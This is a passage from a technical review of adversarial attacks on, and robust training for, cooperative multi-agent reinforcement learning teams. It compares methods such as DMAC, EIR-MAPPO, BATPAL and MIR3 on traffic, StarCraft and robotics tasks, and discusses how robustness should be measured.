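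Their most striking results come from a traffic task with up to 20 cars and four junctions, in which the cars send each other their full observations. Without an attack, the team gets a reward of −28.2 and has 0.14 collisions per episode. The table compares several rules for choosing which car to attack and when, each of which attacks about half of the steps.

| The attacker strikes according to | Victim's action changed | Reward | Collisions |
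|---|---|---|---|
| how strongly messages affect the victim's worst-rated action | 99% | −218.4 | 18.0 |
| the gap between the victim's best and worst action values | 96% | −188.7 | 15.2 |
| the victim's highest action value | 100% | −58.0 | 2.8 |
| the ratio of its highest to its lowest action value | 100% | −29.4 | 0.2 |

All four attacks changed the victim's action almost every time, yet the last did practically no harm. Each car can only stop or go, so all the attacks force the same kind of mistake. The difference in harm must come mainly from which cars they mislead and when. As in MARTA's traffic task, a mistake at a junction does far more harm than one on an open road.

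The choice of message mattered less in this task. Attacking random messages instead of the most influential ones gave a reward of −227.7, so the attack was no weaker than the one in the table, which gave −218.4. The choice did matter in a hunting task with diagonal movement. With three quarters of the steps attacked, one version of the attack cut the reward from 35.6 to 20.8 when it altered random messages and to 17.1 when it altered the most influential ones. Standen and colleagues found that their methods made attacks more effective in half of the 30 scenarios.

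Attacking more often didn't always do more damage. In the traffic task, raising the share of attacked steps to three quarters improved the reward from −218.4 to −177.6 under the attack in the table's top row, but lowered it further, to −261.1, under the attack in the second row.

Teams trained with RIAL, a method in which agents learn their own short messages, were much harder to disrupt. In the large traffic task, their reward fell from −25.8 to −32.8 at worst. But the attack budget gave them an advantage, because the attacker could move a message by a distance of only 1, which was too little to turn it into another valid message. RIAL's messages are pairs of numbers, each 1 or −1, so any two different messages are at least 2 apart. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how RIAL would perform against an attacker that can forge whole messages.

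Some attacks helped the team. In a navigation task with shared observations, attacks on a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to as much as 2.04. Standen and colleagues conclude that the teams had not learned the best policy. This undermines the attack's assumption that the victim's own values correctly identify its worst action.

### Spreading communication over more channels

A team that depends on a few communication links is vulnerable when one fails. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the messages sent by a StarCraft team trained with T2MAC, a method that learns which agents should talk to each other. They found that 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication.

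Their method, DMAC, trains an attacker to find and block the channels that matter most. At every step, the attacker decides separately for each pair of agents whether to block their channel, which means 36 decisions for a team of nine. Its objective combines the team's reward with the number of blocked channels, so the attacker does best by harming the team while blocking few channels. Like MARTA's penalty per fault, this discourages blocking without setting a hard cap. The team then retrains its communication under these attacks and has to find other routes for its information.

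The table gives success rates in per cent for T2MAC teams. AME and R-MACRL are existing defences. AME combines decisions based on several random subsets of the messages, and R-MACRL looks for corrupted messages and tries to repair them.

| Condition | Team | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic | Hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Plain | 81.2 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 88.6 |
| No attack | DMAC | 83.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 90.7 |
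| Learned attack | Plain | 27.8 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| Learned attack | AME | 37.6 | 42.4 | 50.8 | 40.5 |
| Learned attack | R-MACRL | 33.2 | 39.8 | 47.4 | 38.2 |
| Learned attack | DMAC | 60.4 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 66.3 |
| Random messages | Plain | 32.1 | 37.7 | 43.6 | 39.1 |
| Random messages | DMAC | 69.9 | 70.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |

DMAC roughly doubled the success rate under the learned attack in StarCraft and in navigation, and it slightly improved clean performance in all four tasks. DMAC's training attacker blocked messages, but the benefit carried over to the test attacks, which changed the content of messages instead. The results were similar for I2C, another method of learning whom to talk to, whose StarCraft win rate under the learned attack rose from 22.4% to 58.3%.

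The learned attack was probably not close to the worst case. In the traffic task, random messages did slightly more harm to the plain team than the learned attack did, and in the hunting task the two attacks differed by about one point. Random messages here can take any valid value, so they are a much stronger disturbance than the small random noise in Zhou and Liu's experiments.

Communication became more even. In StarCraft, the frequency of the busiest channel fell from 47.3 to 42.5 and that of the quietest rose from 8.2 to 15.2, while the average hardly changed. In the hunting task the average rose by about 9%, so the extra robustness required slightly more communication. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more even structure, which is plausible, but retraining with blocked channels also teaches agents to manage when a message is missing. Training a team to spread its messages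 evenly without any attacks would help separate the two effects.

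## A teammate under hostile control for a whole episode

In the attacks described here, an attacker takes over an agent at the start of an episode and chooses all its actions until the end, whereas a false observation misleads an agent that still follows its cooperative policy. The budget limits the number of hostile agents, usually to one, but not when they act. In a 30-step battle, a hostile Marine can take 30 harmful actions, while ROMANCE's attackers could force at most eight.

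Computer scientists call such a teammate Byzantine, after a classic problem in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. A Byzantine agent keeps acting and may look normal while it works against the team. Because the same agent is compromised throughout the episode, its teammates can learn which one it is from its behavior.

### Hidden types and changing beliefs

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models this as a game in which agents don't know which of their teammates are hostile. At the start of an episode, every agent randomly receives a hidden type, 0 for cooperative or 1 for hostile. A hostile agent executes the attacker's actions instead of its own. The cooperative agents start with a prior belief about the types, update it by Bayes' rule as they observe the episode, and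 act on the updated belief.

Suppose two robots earn 10 if they lift a crate together and nothing if one of them sabotages the lift. Either robot can instead carry a smaller load alone and earn 4. If a robot thinks there is a 0.1 probability that its partner is hostile, lifting together is worth 9 on average. Then the partner backs away from the crate, which cooperative robots do 5% of the time and hostile ones 60%. The probability that the partner is hostile rises to 0.57, and lifting together is now worth 4.3. If the partner backs away again, the probability rises to 0.94 and the robot should work alone.

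Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier robust training, which they say weights the types by the prior belief throughout the episode. They prove that, as time goes to infinity and beliefs converge on the truth, acting on updated beliefs does at least as well against a worst-case attacker as acting on the prior. But a StarCraft battle is short, and an attacker can hide its type by behaving well until the decisive moment. For example, if a hostile robot never backs away, its partner has no warning before the lift.

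A team with memory that maximised its average return from the start of the episode would already take the evidence into account, because the best action after any history is the one that is best under the updated belief. A separate belief is therefore most useful as an aid to learning.

EIR-MAPPO trains a neural network to estimate the types from an agent's history. This is possible because the algorithm has access to the true types during training. The policy, trained with MAPPO, receives the estimate as an input. The attacker learns faster than the team, so that the team always faces a near-optimal attack on its current policy.

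Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO on a small matrix game, on Level-Based Foraging and on a StarCraft map where four Marines fight three, so the sides are even when one Marine is hostile. After training each team, they trained a new attacker for every agent in it. EIR-MAPPO did about as well as a team told the true types, and it matched plain MAPPO when there was no attack. Its average reward across hostile agents, random agents, false observations and attackers trained on other teams was higher than the baselines' by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft.

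Recorded battles show the difference beliefs can make. In a team trained by the same algorithm without beliefs, a hostile Marine moved forward and two half-healthy Marines retreated as if help were coming, which left an injured teammate exposed to die at once. The EIR-MAPPO team, which had beliefs, pulled injured Marines back, sent a healthy one forward and kept its fire on one enemy at a time.

EIR-MAPPO also withstood false observations, although its training included none, whereas a method designed for false observations did not withstand hostile actions. Li and colleagues explain that a false observation does harm only by changing an agent's action, so a team that can cope with bad actions also has some protection against false observations.

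### The case against a single worst-case attacker

EIR-MAPPO still trains against one kind of enemy, an attacker that tries to minimise the team's reward. Kazari and Dán raise three objections to this:

1. Real attackers may want something else, and broken agents want nothing at all. A policy designed for the worst case may be a poor response to either.
2. The search for the worst attacker is a hard optimisation problem. Gradient methods can settle on an attacker that no small change would improve but that is far from the worst one.
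3. A team that meets only variations of one attacker can overfit to it. Against a different attacker it may not achieve even the minimum return that worst-case training is supposed to guarantee.

Their experiments support the last two objections. On the map 2s3z, they tested a team trained by Generalised Max-min, in which the hostile agent attacks half the time and cooperates otherwise. The team won 64% of battles against the attacker it had trained against, 1% against an attacker from RAP's training, and none against one of the attackers from Kazari and Dán's method.

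Their method, BATPAL, keeps the hidden types and the beliefs but trains the team against several attackers that do different amounts of harm.

### Measuring severity on a reference team

BATPAL first trains an ordinary cooperative team, the reference team, which never changes afterwards. Let $V_{max}$ be its return when nobody attacks and $V_{min}$ its return when a given agent does as much harm as it can. If an attacker $\rho$ that controls this agent leaves the reference team with a return of $V(\rho)$, its severity is

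$$\eta(\rho) = \frac{V_{max} - V(\rho)}{V_{max} - V_{min}}.$$

Severity is thus the share of the possible loss that the attacker causes. On 2s3z, Kazari and Dán use $V_{max} = 15.3$ and $V_{min} = 4$, so an attacker can take away at most 11.3. An attacker that leaves the reference team with 11 has a severity of (15.3 − 11) / 11.3, or 0.38.

BATPAL divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal bands, normally four. (This $K$ is unrelated to ROMANCE's budget.) The example falls in band 2.

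| Band | Severity | Return left to the reference team on 2s3z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0 to 0.25 | 12.5 to 15.3 |
| 2 | above 0.25 to 0.5 | 9.7 to 12.5 |
| 3 | above 0.5 to 0.75 | 6.8 to 9.7 |
| 4 | above 0.75 to 1 | 4 to 6.8 |

The bands let BATPAL sort attackers without knowing their objectives. Kazari and Dán prove that every band contains at least one attacker if agents observe the full state. They also prove that two attackers with different effects on the reference team must behave differently, but the guaranteed difference is tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, a gap of 5 in return guarantees a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 0.00125, so two attackers on either side of a boundary between bands can behave almost identically.

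### Finding the worst attacker in each band

Within each band, BATPAL looks for the attacker that does most harm to the team in training. Suppose band 2 allows returns between $l$ and $h$ for the reference team. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\rho} V_{team}(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad l \le V_{ref}(\rho) \le h.$$

The two returns come from different teams, so the algorithm needs two sets of episodes. Kazari and Dán call this an externally constrained problem. To keep the attacker inside its band, they add a penalty that grows without limit as the attacker nears an edge:

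$$V_{team}(\rho) - \lambda\log\big(V_{ref}(\rho)-l\big) - \lambda\log\big(h-V_{ref}(\rho)\big).$$

In the middle of a band, the two penalty terms are equal and opposite. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an attacker 0.1 above the lower edge of band 2 gains almost as much from raising the reference team's return as from lowering the other team's. If an attacker leaves its band, the update drops the original goal and moves the attacker back into the band.

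One round of training runs as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a type, which is either "no attack" or a combination of a hostile agent and a band.
2. The team plays a batch of episodes against the attacker for that type, and each agent estimates the type as it plays.
3. If there is an attack, the reference team plays a batch against the same attacker.
4. The algorithm updates the belief network, the team's policy and that one attacker.

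Kazari and Dán prove that the constrained search comes close to a point where no small change improves the attacker, provided its step sizes are carefully chosen. Those step sizes are impractical to compute, so the experiments use a version based on PPO that the proof doesn't cover. Replacing PPO's limited updates with plain gradient steps lowered the win rate against one attacker on 2s3z from 72% to 41%, probably because the attackers went outside their bands.

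### Regret, and a bound that asks for little

Kazari and Dán judge a policy by its Bayesian regret. For each possible attacker, they take the best return any team could achieve against it and subtract the return of the team under test. They then average these gaps, weighting each by the attacker's prior probability.

The crate example illustrates the first objection. A robot that always lifts with its partner has a regret of 0 if the partner is cooperative and 4 if it is hostile. A robot that always works alone has a regret of 6 with a cooperative partner and 0 with a hostile one. If one partner in ten is hostile, the average regret is 0.4 for lifting together and 5.4 for working alone. A worst-case planner would still work alone, because that guarantees a reward of 4 with any partner.

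The best achievable return does not depend on the team under test, so minimising Bayesian regret is the same as maximising average return over the prior. The best policy therefore depends heavily on the prior. BATPAL gives all types equal weight in training, so at least four episodes in five contain an attack. Hostile partners are then so common that a robot with no evidence about whether its own partners are hostile does better by working alone.

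The main guarantee concerns a policy trained for the worst attacker in band $k$. If agents observe the full state, its regret against any attacker in that band is at most

$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{max} - V_{min}).$$

On 2s3z with four bands, this allows a regret of about 2.8 in band 1 and 11.3 in band 4. With one band, the limit would be 11.3 for every attacker, however mild. Kazari and Dán present this as an advantage of dividing attackers by severity.

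But the reference team satisfies the same bound without robust training, because an attacker in band 1 by definition causes it at most a quarter of the possible loss, and no team can do better than $V_{max}$. The bound also applies to a separate policy for each band, whereas BATPAL trains one policy for all of them. Evidence that the training works therefore has to come from experiments.

### What BATPAL achieved

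Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL with plain MAPPO and three robust methods in foraging, in Spread (a task where three agents must cover several landmarks) and on two StarCraft maps. The table shows average results against three attackers that none of the methods had faced in training. One attacker only minimises the team's reward, and the other two also try to look normal. The StarCraft figures are win rates in per cent. The others are rewards, scaled so that 0 is the lowest score in the comparison and 100 is the highest.

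| Team | Foraging | Spread | 2s3z | MMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MAPPO | 28 | 58 | 16 | 45 |
| RAP | 23 | 13 | 38 | 80 |
| Generalised Max-min | 39 | 60 | 30 | 78 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 24 | 49 | 39 | 72 |
| BATPAL | 49 | 73 | 65 | 88 |
| Trained for the known attacker | 58 | 78 | 83 | 91 |

BATPAL outperformed the other robust methods on all four tasks. Without attacks, it performed as well as plain MAPPO, so the heavy weight on attacks did not visibly reduce its normal performance. Part of its lead in foraging is unrelated to attacks, because EIR-MAPPO scored only 59 there even without them. BATPAL took 10 to 19% longer to train than EIR-MAPPO.

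The bottom row shows how much a team could gain from knowing which attacker it faces. Kazari and Dán describe BATPAL's regret as close to zero in many cases. On 2s3z, that holds for the attacker that only minimises reward, against which BATPAL won 72% of battles and the specially trained team won 75%. Against one of the attackers that try to look normal, BATPAL won 52% and the specially trained team won 83%.

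BATPAL was not the best team in every test. An attacker from EIR-MAPPO's training cut its win rate on 2s3z to 38%, so its worst-case win rate on that map is no higher than that. On 11m, a map with eleven Marines, BATPAL won 29% of games against the same kind of attacker, while EIR-MAPPO won 51% and RAP won 49%.

Severity also poorly predicted how hard an attacker was for a trained team. From the mildest band to the most severe, BATPAL won 66%, 55%, 60% and 70% of its battles on 2s3z. An attacker in band 1 must do little harm to the reference team, but it can exploit whatever the new team does differently.

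The number of bands mattered a lot on 2s3z. Against the reward-minimising attacker, the win rate was 16% with three bands, 72% with four and 79% with five. On MMM, the win rate stayed between 87% and 89%. Kazari and Dán don't report how much results varied between runs for this comparison, so some of the jump on 2s3z may be luck.

Removing the beliefs also lowered the win rate against the same attacker on 2s3z, from 72% to 33%. Surprisingly, giving the agents the true type instead of an estimate was almost as bad, at 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that a type records only the severity of an attack, and attackers of equal severity can behave very differently. The agents may also do worse without the belief network because, in the published settings, it is the only part that has a memory of the episode.

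ROMANCE shows how different this threat is from a few forced actions. Its published 2s3z team won 97% of battles without an attack, 23% against the mildest BATPAL attacker and between 5% and 8% against the others. Kazari and Dán acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since ROMANCE trains teams to withstand a limited number of attacks.

When several agents are hostile, BATPAL treats them as one agent with a joint action. A team of ten has 120 possible groups of three, so training soon takes a lot of computation. On MMM, a team trained for three hostile agents won 32% of battles when two of its agents were minimising reward. When three were, it won none, and neither did teams trained with the other methods. The task may be impossible with that many hostile agents.

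### Learning while a hidden agent interferes

All these methods train in a simulator where the designers control the attacker and know which agent is hostile. A team that must learn during real operation has neither advantage. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, from August 2026, analyses this problem. A central learner plans every agent's action, and a fixed group of hostile agents sees the plan and may replace their own actions in it. The learner sees the reward and the next state, but never which agents changed their actions or what they did instead.

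Let $W(\pi)$ be the worst-case return of policy $\pi$, $v^*$ the highest worst-case return that any policy can achieve, and $m_e$ the expected return in episode $e$ against the attack that actually took place. The paper measures learning by security regret, which splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(v^* - W(\pi_e)\big) = \underbrace{\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(v^* - m_e\big)}_{\text{return regret}} + \underbrace{\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(m_e - W(\pi_e)\big)}_{\text{response gap}}.$$

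The learner can reduce the first part by learning from its rewards. The second part measures how far the attacker held back, and the learner cannot observe it.

Suppose a healthy agent pulls one of two levers while a hostile agent controls a switch. One lever always earns 1, and the other earns 1 only while the switch is off. If the attacker leaves the switch off in every episode, both levers always earn 1 and the learner never finds out which one is safe. For any learning algorithm, there is then an arrangement of the levers in which it pulls the vulnerable one at least half the time on average. The paper proves that the algorithm's security regret in that case is at least $E/2$ after $E$ episodes, even though it earns the full reward in every episode.

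An attacker that always does the most damage it can is easier to learn from, because the response gap is then zero. The paper gives an algorithm for this case whose expected regret over $E$ episodes is at most proportional to $H^2S\sqrt{AE}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. Regret per episode therefore approaches zero as $E$ grows. The algorithm does not need to identify the hostile agents. If the attacker does less damage than it could, the response gap is added to the bound.

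The result is far from practical. It relies on a planning step for which the paper gives no efficient method, and $A$ grows exponentially with the size of the team. The constants are also so large that, in a task with five steps, ten states and four joint actions, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 20 billion episodes.

The best defence depends on what the attacker knows. Randomising gains the team nothing if the attacker sees the plan before acting, but it can be essential if the attacker must act without seeing the plan, as it is for the two robots that have to press matching buttons.

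Earlier research on learning from corrupted data offers a different kind of guarantee, which assumes a normal environment and a budget on the total departure from it. This guarantee doesn't cover a hostile agent that may act at every step, for two reasons. First, one agent can corrupt 300,000 steps over 10,000 episodes of 30 steps. If the permitted loss grows in proportion to the corruption, the guarantee may then allow the team to lose everything. Second, the guarantee compares the learner with the best policy for the normal environment, which is the wrong target. In the crate example, that policy is to lift together, which earns nothing with a hostile partner, while the policy with the best worst case is to work alone.

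### Requiring the adversary to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues limit which policies the adversary can use, rather than how many agents can be hostile. As in their small matrix game, the adversary's policy must be the best response to some possible partner, which rules out pure sabotage.

Their algorithm, rational policy gradient, enforces this indirectly. In a separate copy of the game, the adversary trains only to score well with a helper called a manipulator. The manipulator calculates how its choices will change the adversary's next learning steps, and acts so that the adversary, by learning to work well with it, picks up habits that clash with the team under test. The adversary also trains a little with its real partner, because otherwise the manipulator could succeed just by keeping it unprepared to play with that partner.

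In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, two copies of an ordinary agent scored 240 together. Paired with a rational adversary, the same agent scored 4.6. It had learned to rely on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, and the adversary moved anticlockwise. Either direction works well when both cooks follow it, so a new human or robot partner could expose this weakness by accident.

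The training results come from a simpler game in which two agents collect coins and earn a reward of 1 if they meet with matching colours. The table shows average rewards for agents trained in different ways. The first rational attack minimises the agent's reward. The second searches for partners with whom this agent does badly but another could do well.

| Training | With training partner | Rational attack on reward | Rational attack on regret | Unrestricted sabotage |
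|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational, on reward | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Rational, on regret | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0 |

Ordinary adversarial training failed completely, because the adversary collected no coins and its partner had nothing to learn from. Training against a rational adversary that targets regret gave the best balance. The self-play agent looks robust under the first attack but very fragile under the second, so the first attack evidently did not expose its weakness.

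The method gives up protection against deliberate sabotage. No agent can earn anything in this game if its partner refuses to play, so the zeros in the last column don't prove that the training failed. In a larger team, the healthy members could often carry on without the saboteur's help, but this training gives them no practice at doing so. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that the adversaries the method finds are rational. The method also takes a lot of computation, and adding manipulators made one of their algorithms about three times slower.

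### Training with no attacker at all

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* introduces MIR3, which removes the attacker from training. Its starting point is that the number of possible hostile groups grows exponentially with the size of the team, so an algorithm that tries them all will explore each one badly. MIR3 instead trains the team in normal conditions and replaces the reward at each step with

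$$r_t - \lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t),$$

where $I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t)$ is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions. IBAL's attacker cuts the links between agents by force, whereas MIR3 charges the team for relying on its history in the first place.

Suppose an agent always advances after half of all histories and always retreats after the other half. The mutual information is then 0.69, as it was for the two Marines who always shared a target. If the agent follows this rule only 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the mutual information falls to 0.19. An agent that always advances has a mutual information of zero, and a hostile teammate cannot change its actions. The penalty thus favours actions useful in most situations and discourages strong reactions to what others do.

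The paper claims that this penalised reward is a lower bound on robustness, but in StarCraft the bound is almost uninformative, because even a team that earns nothing under attack satisfies it. The bounded quantity is the sum of the clean return, the average worst-case return under attack, and terms for the randomness of the policy. When rewards are never negative, none of these parts can be negative, so the sum is at least as large as the clean return. Subtracting a penalty from the clean return only makes the bound easier to satisfy.

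The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers tested MIR3 on six StarCraft tasks, adding units to the team because one hostile unit made the original battles unwinnable. They then trained a new worst-case attacker against each finished team. With both QMIX and MADDPG, MIR3 was more robust than the methods that trained with adversaries, and it did not lose performance when no unit was hostile. With MADDPG, its teams concentrated their fire even while a hostile unit tried to draw them away. MIR3 also outperformed the other methods when two units were hostile.

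The comparison did not include EIR-MAPPO or ROMANCE. Three of the four robust baselines treat every other agent as a possible adversary, which tends to make a team too pessimistic, so they are fairly easy to beat.

MIR3 added only about 11% to MADDPG's training time in StarCraft and 17% to QMIX's. The researchers also transferred their policies to ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place while one of them was hostile. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than the best alternative's, and plain MADDPG failed completely on the robots.

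The weight $\lambda$ must be chosen carefully. On the map with four Marines against three, small weights improved robustness and slightly improved clean performance. With weights above 0.0005, both collapsed because the agents could no longer use what they had seen. The researchers also acknowledge that training directly against the worst attacker may work better when a task has only one or a few possible threats.

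MIR3 makes agents somewhat less able to adapt. EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL rely on agents observing their teammates' behaviour and changing their plans when one looks hostile, and MIR3 penalises that kind of change. In the crate example, the penalty would push the robot towards one fixed choice, although the best choice depends on whether its partner has backed away.

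## How robustness is measured and what the scores establish

Testing a team against an attack gives only an upper bound on its worst-case return, because a stronger attack may exist within the same budget. If a team wins 80% of its battles against a trained attacker, its worst-case win rate is at most 80%. The true rate could be 78% if the team is robust, or 5% if the attacker learned badly.

Comparisons between teams have the same weakness. If team A wins 80% of its games against some attacker and team B wins 60%, A does better against that attacker. To show that A also has the better worst case, researchers would need to prove that A wins more than 60% against every attacker within the budget, which they can't do by testing particular attackers.

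### Lowering the ceiling

The most useful step in measuring robustness is to freeze the finished team and train a new attacker against it, since an attacker trained against another team may miss this team's mistakes. The new attacker's training can still stall, so testers need several runs with different random seeds, and preferably several kinds of attack.

Two simple checks can show that an attacker failed to learn. The team should never perform better when the attacker has a larger budget, and a learned attack should do at least as much harm as a random one with the same budget.

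In Lee and colleagues' rerun, EGA, the evolutionary attacker from ROMANCE, did no better than random attacks on two maps. On MMM, plain QMIX won 70.6% of battles under EGA and 66.4% under random attacks. On 8m, it won 71.2% and 69.0%. These differences are well within the variation between runs, but an attacker that does no better than random attacks cannot be close to the worst case. In Yuan and colleagues' original tests, however, plain QMIX won 37.9% of battles on MMM and 42.7% on 8m under EGA, compared with 70.0% and 66.2% under random attacks.

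Reporting the lowest score from many attackers can make a team look less robust than it is. Suppose a team would win 80% of its battles in the long run against each of ten attackers, and a tester runs 32 battles against each. Each measured win rate would have a standard deviation of about seven points, so the lowest of the ten would average about 69%. Choosing the strongest attacker on one set of battles and reporting the team's score against it on a new set avoids this bias.

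In a small enough game, backward calculation, as in the two-route example, gives the exact worst-case score because it covers every state and every remaining budget. Four agents without memory on an 8×8 grid can stand in about 15 million arrangements. With fixed obstacles and goals, a table for zero to eight remaining forced actions needs about 137 million entries, which one computer can hold. A fifth agent makes the table 60 times larger, and StarCraft is far too large for this method. Small games are still useful for calibration, since the gap between a learned attacker's score and the exact score measures how much the attacker misses.

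### One attack, two papers, two results

Under attack by EGA on 2s3z, plain QMIX wins 26.7% of games in Yuan and colleagues' paper and 54.0% in Lee and colleagues'. Both papers allow eight forced actions, so the budget does not explain the difference. Without an attack, the win rates are 92.8% and 98.0%, only about five points apart.

Variation between training runs is also too small to explain the gap. Over five runs, Yuan and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of ±4.3 points, or roughly 22–31%. Lee and colleagues, also using five runs, report a standard deviation of 7.6 points, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±9.4 points, or roughly 45–63%. The two intervals do not overlap.

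The teams perform similarly in both papers under random attacks. Plain QMIX won 78.8% in one paper and 80.4% in the other, and ROMANCE won 89.1% and 90.2%. This suggests that the papers differ mainly in their test attackers. Yuan and colleagues describe theirs as high-performing attackers from several extra runs, and when they measure attack quality, they average the five best from each run. Lee and colleagues draw theirs at random from the archive, so their test attackers can include weaker ones.

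Yuan and colleagues also tested other budgets, which allows a rough check of this explanation. Their plain QMIX team won 59.2% against six forced actions and 42.1% against seven, so by interpolation it would win 54% against about 6.3. If Lee and colleagues' attackers were simply weaker, equivalent to 6.3 forced actions instead of eight, the other teams' scores should also match the values interpolated at 6.3. The table shows win rates in per cent.

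| Team | Yuan and colleagues, 8 forced actions | Interpolated to 6.3 | Lee and colleagues, 8 forced actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 26.7 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Random attacks | 48.3 | 65.5 | 65.3 |
| RARL | 56.1 | 70.4 | 62.6 |
| RAP | 64.1 | 79.2 | 70.4 |
| ROMANCE | 81.6 | 88.8 | 79.8 |

Weaker attackers alone would explain the score of the team trained under random attacks almost exactly, but the three teams trained against learned attackers all score eight or nine points lower than this explanation predicts. The gap could be chance for RARL and RAP, whose results vary widely between runs, but this is less likely for ROMANCE, whose standard deviation was only 2.8. The rerun may have had both weaker test attackers and a less robust ROMANCE team, with the two effects cancelling out in ROMANCE's score.

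Differences in training could have made that team less robust. Lee and colleagues trained for three million steps and Yuan and colleagues for 800 generations, which don't convert directly into steps, so it's unclear which group trained longer. Yuan and colleagues also used a slightly lower learning rate on this map, 0.0004 instead of 0.0005.

It is largely unexplained why the attackers would be so much weaker in the rerun. The gap is even larger on 1c3s5z, where plain QMIX won 83.0% in the rerun instead of 35.2%, even though the attackers could force eight actions instead of six. Neither paper makes clear which team its test attackers trained against. Running each paper's attackers against the other paper's teams would settle much of this.

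The difference affects ROMANCE's apparent lead over plain QMIX on 2s3z, which is 55 points in one paper and 26 in the other. Scores from different papers therefore shouldn't be ranked together, even when the map, the budget and the name of the attack are the same.

### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from one

A team may also need to recover after an attack has ended. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure this separately. They define robustness as the expected return while a perturbation $u$ continues, and resilience as the expected return from a disturbed state $s_u$ after the perturbation has stopped:

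$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge t_u}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Here $t_u$ is the time at which the disturbed state occurs. In a power grid, robustness would mean keeping the voltage steady despite faulty sensors, and resilience would mean restoring service after a blackout. A team can have either quality without the other. It may recover well from unusual positions but fail if its sensors remain noisy, or cope with constant noise but fail from a position it did not encounter in training.

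This measure of robustness is an average over perturbations, whereas the worst-case return is a minimum. Suppose one team wins 90% of the time under each of nine perturbations and never wins under the tenth, while another wins 75% of the time under all ten. The first team has the higher average win rate, 81% against 75%, but its worst-case win rate is 0%, compared with 75% for the second.

Each resilience test starts from a disturbed state that the team reached under attack. A team that resists the attack well may start from a milder state, so its resilience score can reflect how little damage it took as well as how well it recovers.

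Li and colleagues tested three algorithms: MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose agents differ. The 18 tasks involve robotic hands, swarms of small drones, traffic control and voltage control. The study reports 82,620 experiments. By their formula, they trained 3,060 models (34 configurations on 18 tasks with five seeds) and scored each one 27 times: once without a perturbation, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience.

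Six of the 13 perturbations alter observations and six alter actions. Each group contains a random disturbance, a step-by-step attack and a learned attack, and each of these is applied either to all agents at a strength of 0.1 or to one agent at 0.2. Strength is the size of the change to an observation, or the probability of replacing an agent's action. The thirteenth perturbation changes features of the environment, such as the size of obstacles, and the researchers report the worst result from 50 sampled settings.

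### What carries over and what doesn't

Teams that performed well without perturbations also tended to perform well under mild ones, but this link weakened steadily as perturbations did more damage. A good score without perturbations is therefore some evidence of robustness to small faults, but little evidence of robustness to severe attacks.

Scores were much less closely related across the three categories of false observations, altered actions and changed environments than within each category. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG benefits from the noise added to its actions throughout training. They conclude that robustness doesn't carry over between these categories, or between attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents.

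The evidence is stronger for the first part than for the second. The reported degrees of freedom are consistent with counting every pair of perturbations twice and, in the comparison of one agent with all, also pairing each perturbation with itself. If so, counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between categories would still be significant, but the difference between one agent and all probably would not.

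The comparison also confounds the number of agents attacked with the number of actions changed. The largest voltage task has 38 agents and about 200 steps per episode. Replacing every agent's action with probability 0.1 changes about 760 actions per episode, while replacing one agent's action with probability 0.2 changes about 40. With two robotic hands, both attacks change about the same number. The size of the learned attack on a single agent is unclear, because the appendix gives its probability as 1 instead of 0.2.

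These results mostly concern teams without robust training, so they don't show that training against one perturbation fails to protect against another. Li and colleagues cite EIR-MAPPO as a team that resisted hostile actions but stayed vulnerable to false observations, although the experiments in the original EIR-MAPPO paper found the opposite.

### Tuning as a rival explanation

Ordinary training settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm in nine of the 18 tasks. Li and colleagues found that performance improved when the network that estimates values learned faster than the one that chooses actions. The Leaky ReLU activation function also helped. Two standard techniques reduced performance on average: GAE, which estimates how much better than expected an action was, and PopArt, which rescales value targets. Sharing one network among all agents also reduced performance on average,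 although it helped when the agents were alike.

Choosing the best settings for each task raised clean performance by 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. Robustness rose even more, by 65.8%, for teams trained with ERNIE, a method designed for robustness. A new method can therefore appear much more robust than an old one only because its designers tuned it more carefully. WALL's lead over older methods may reflect this difference in tuning, since Lee and colleagues did not retune the older methods.

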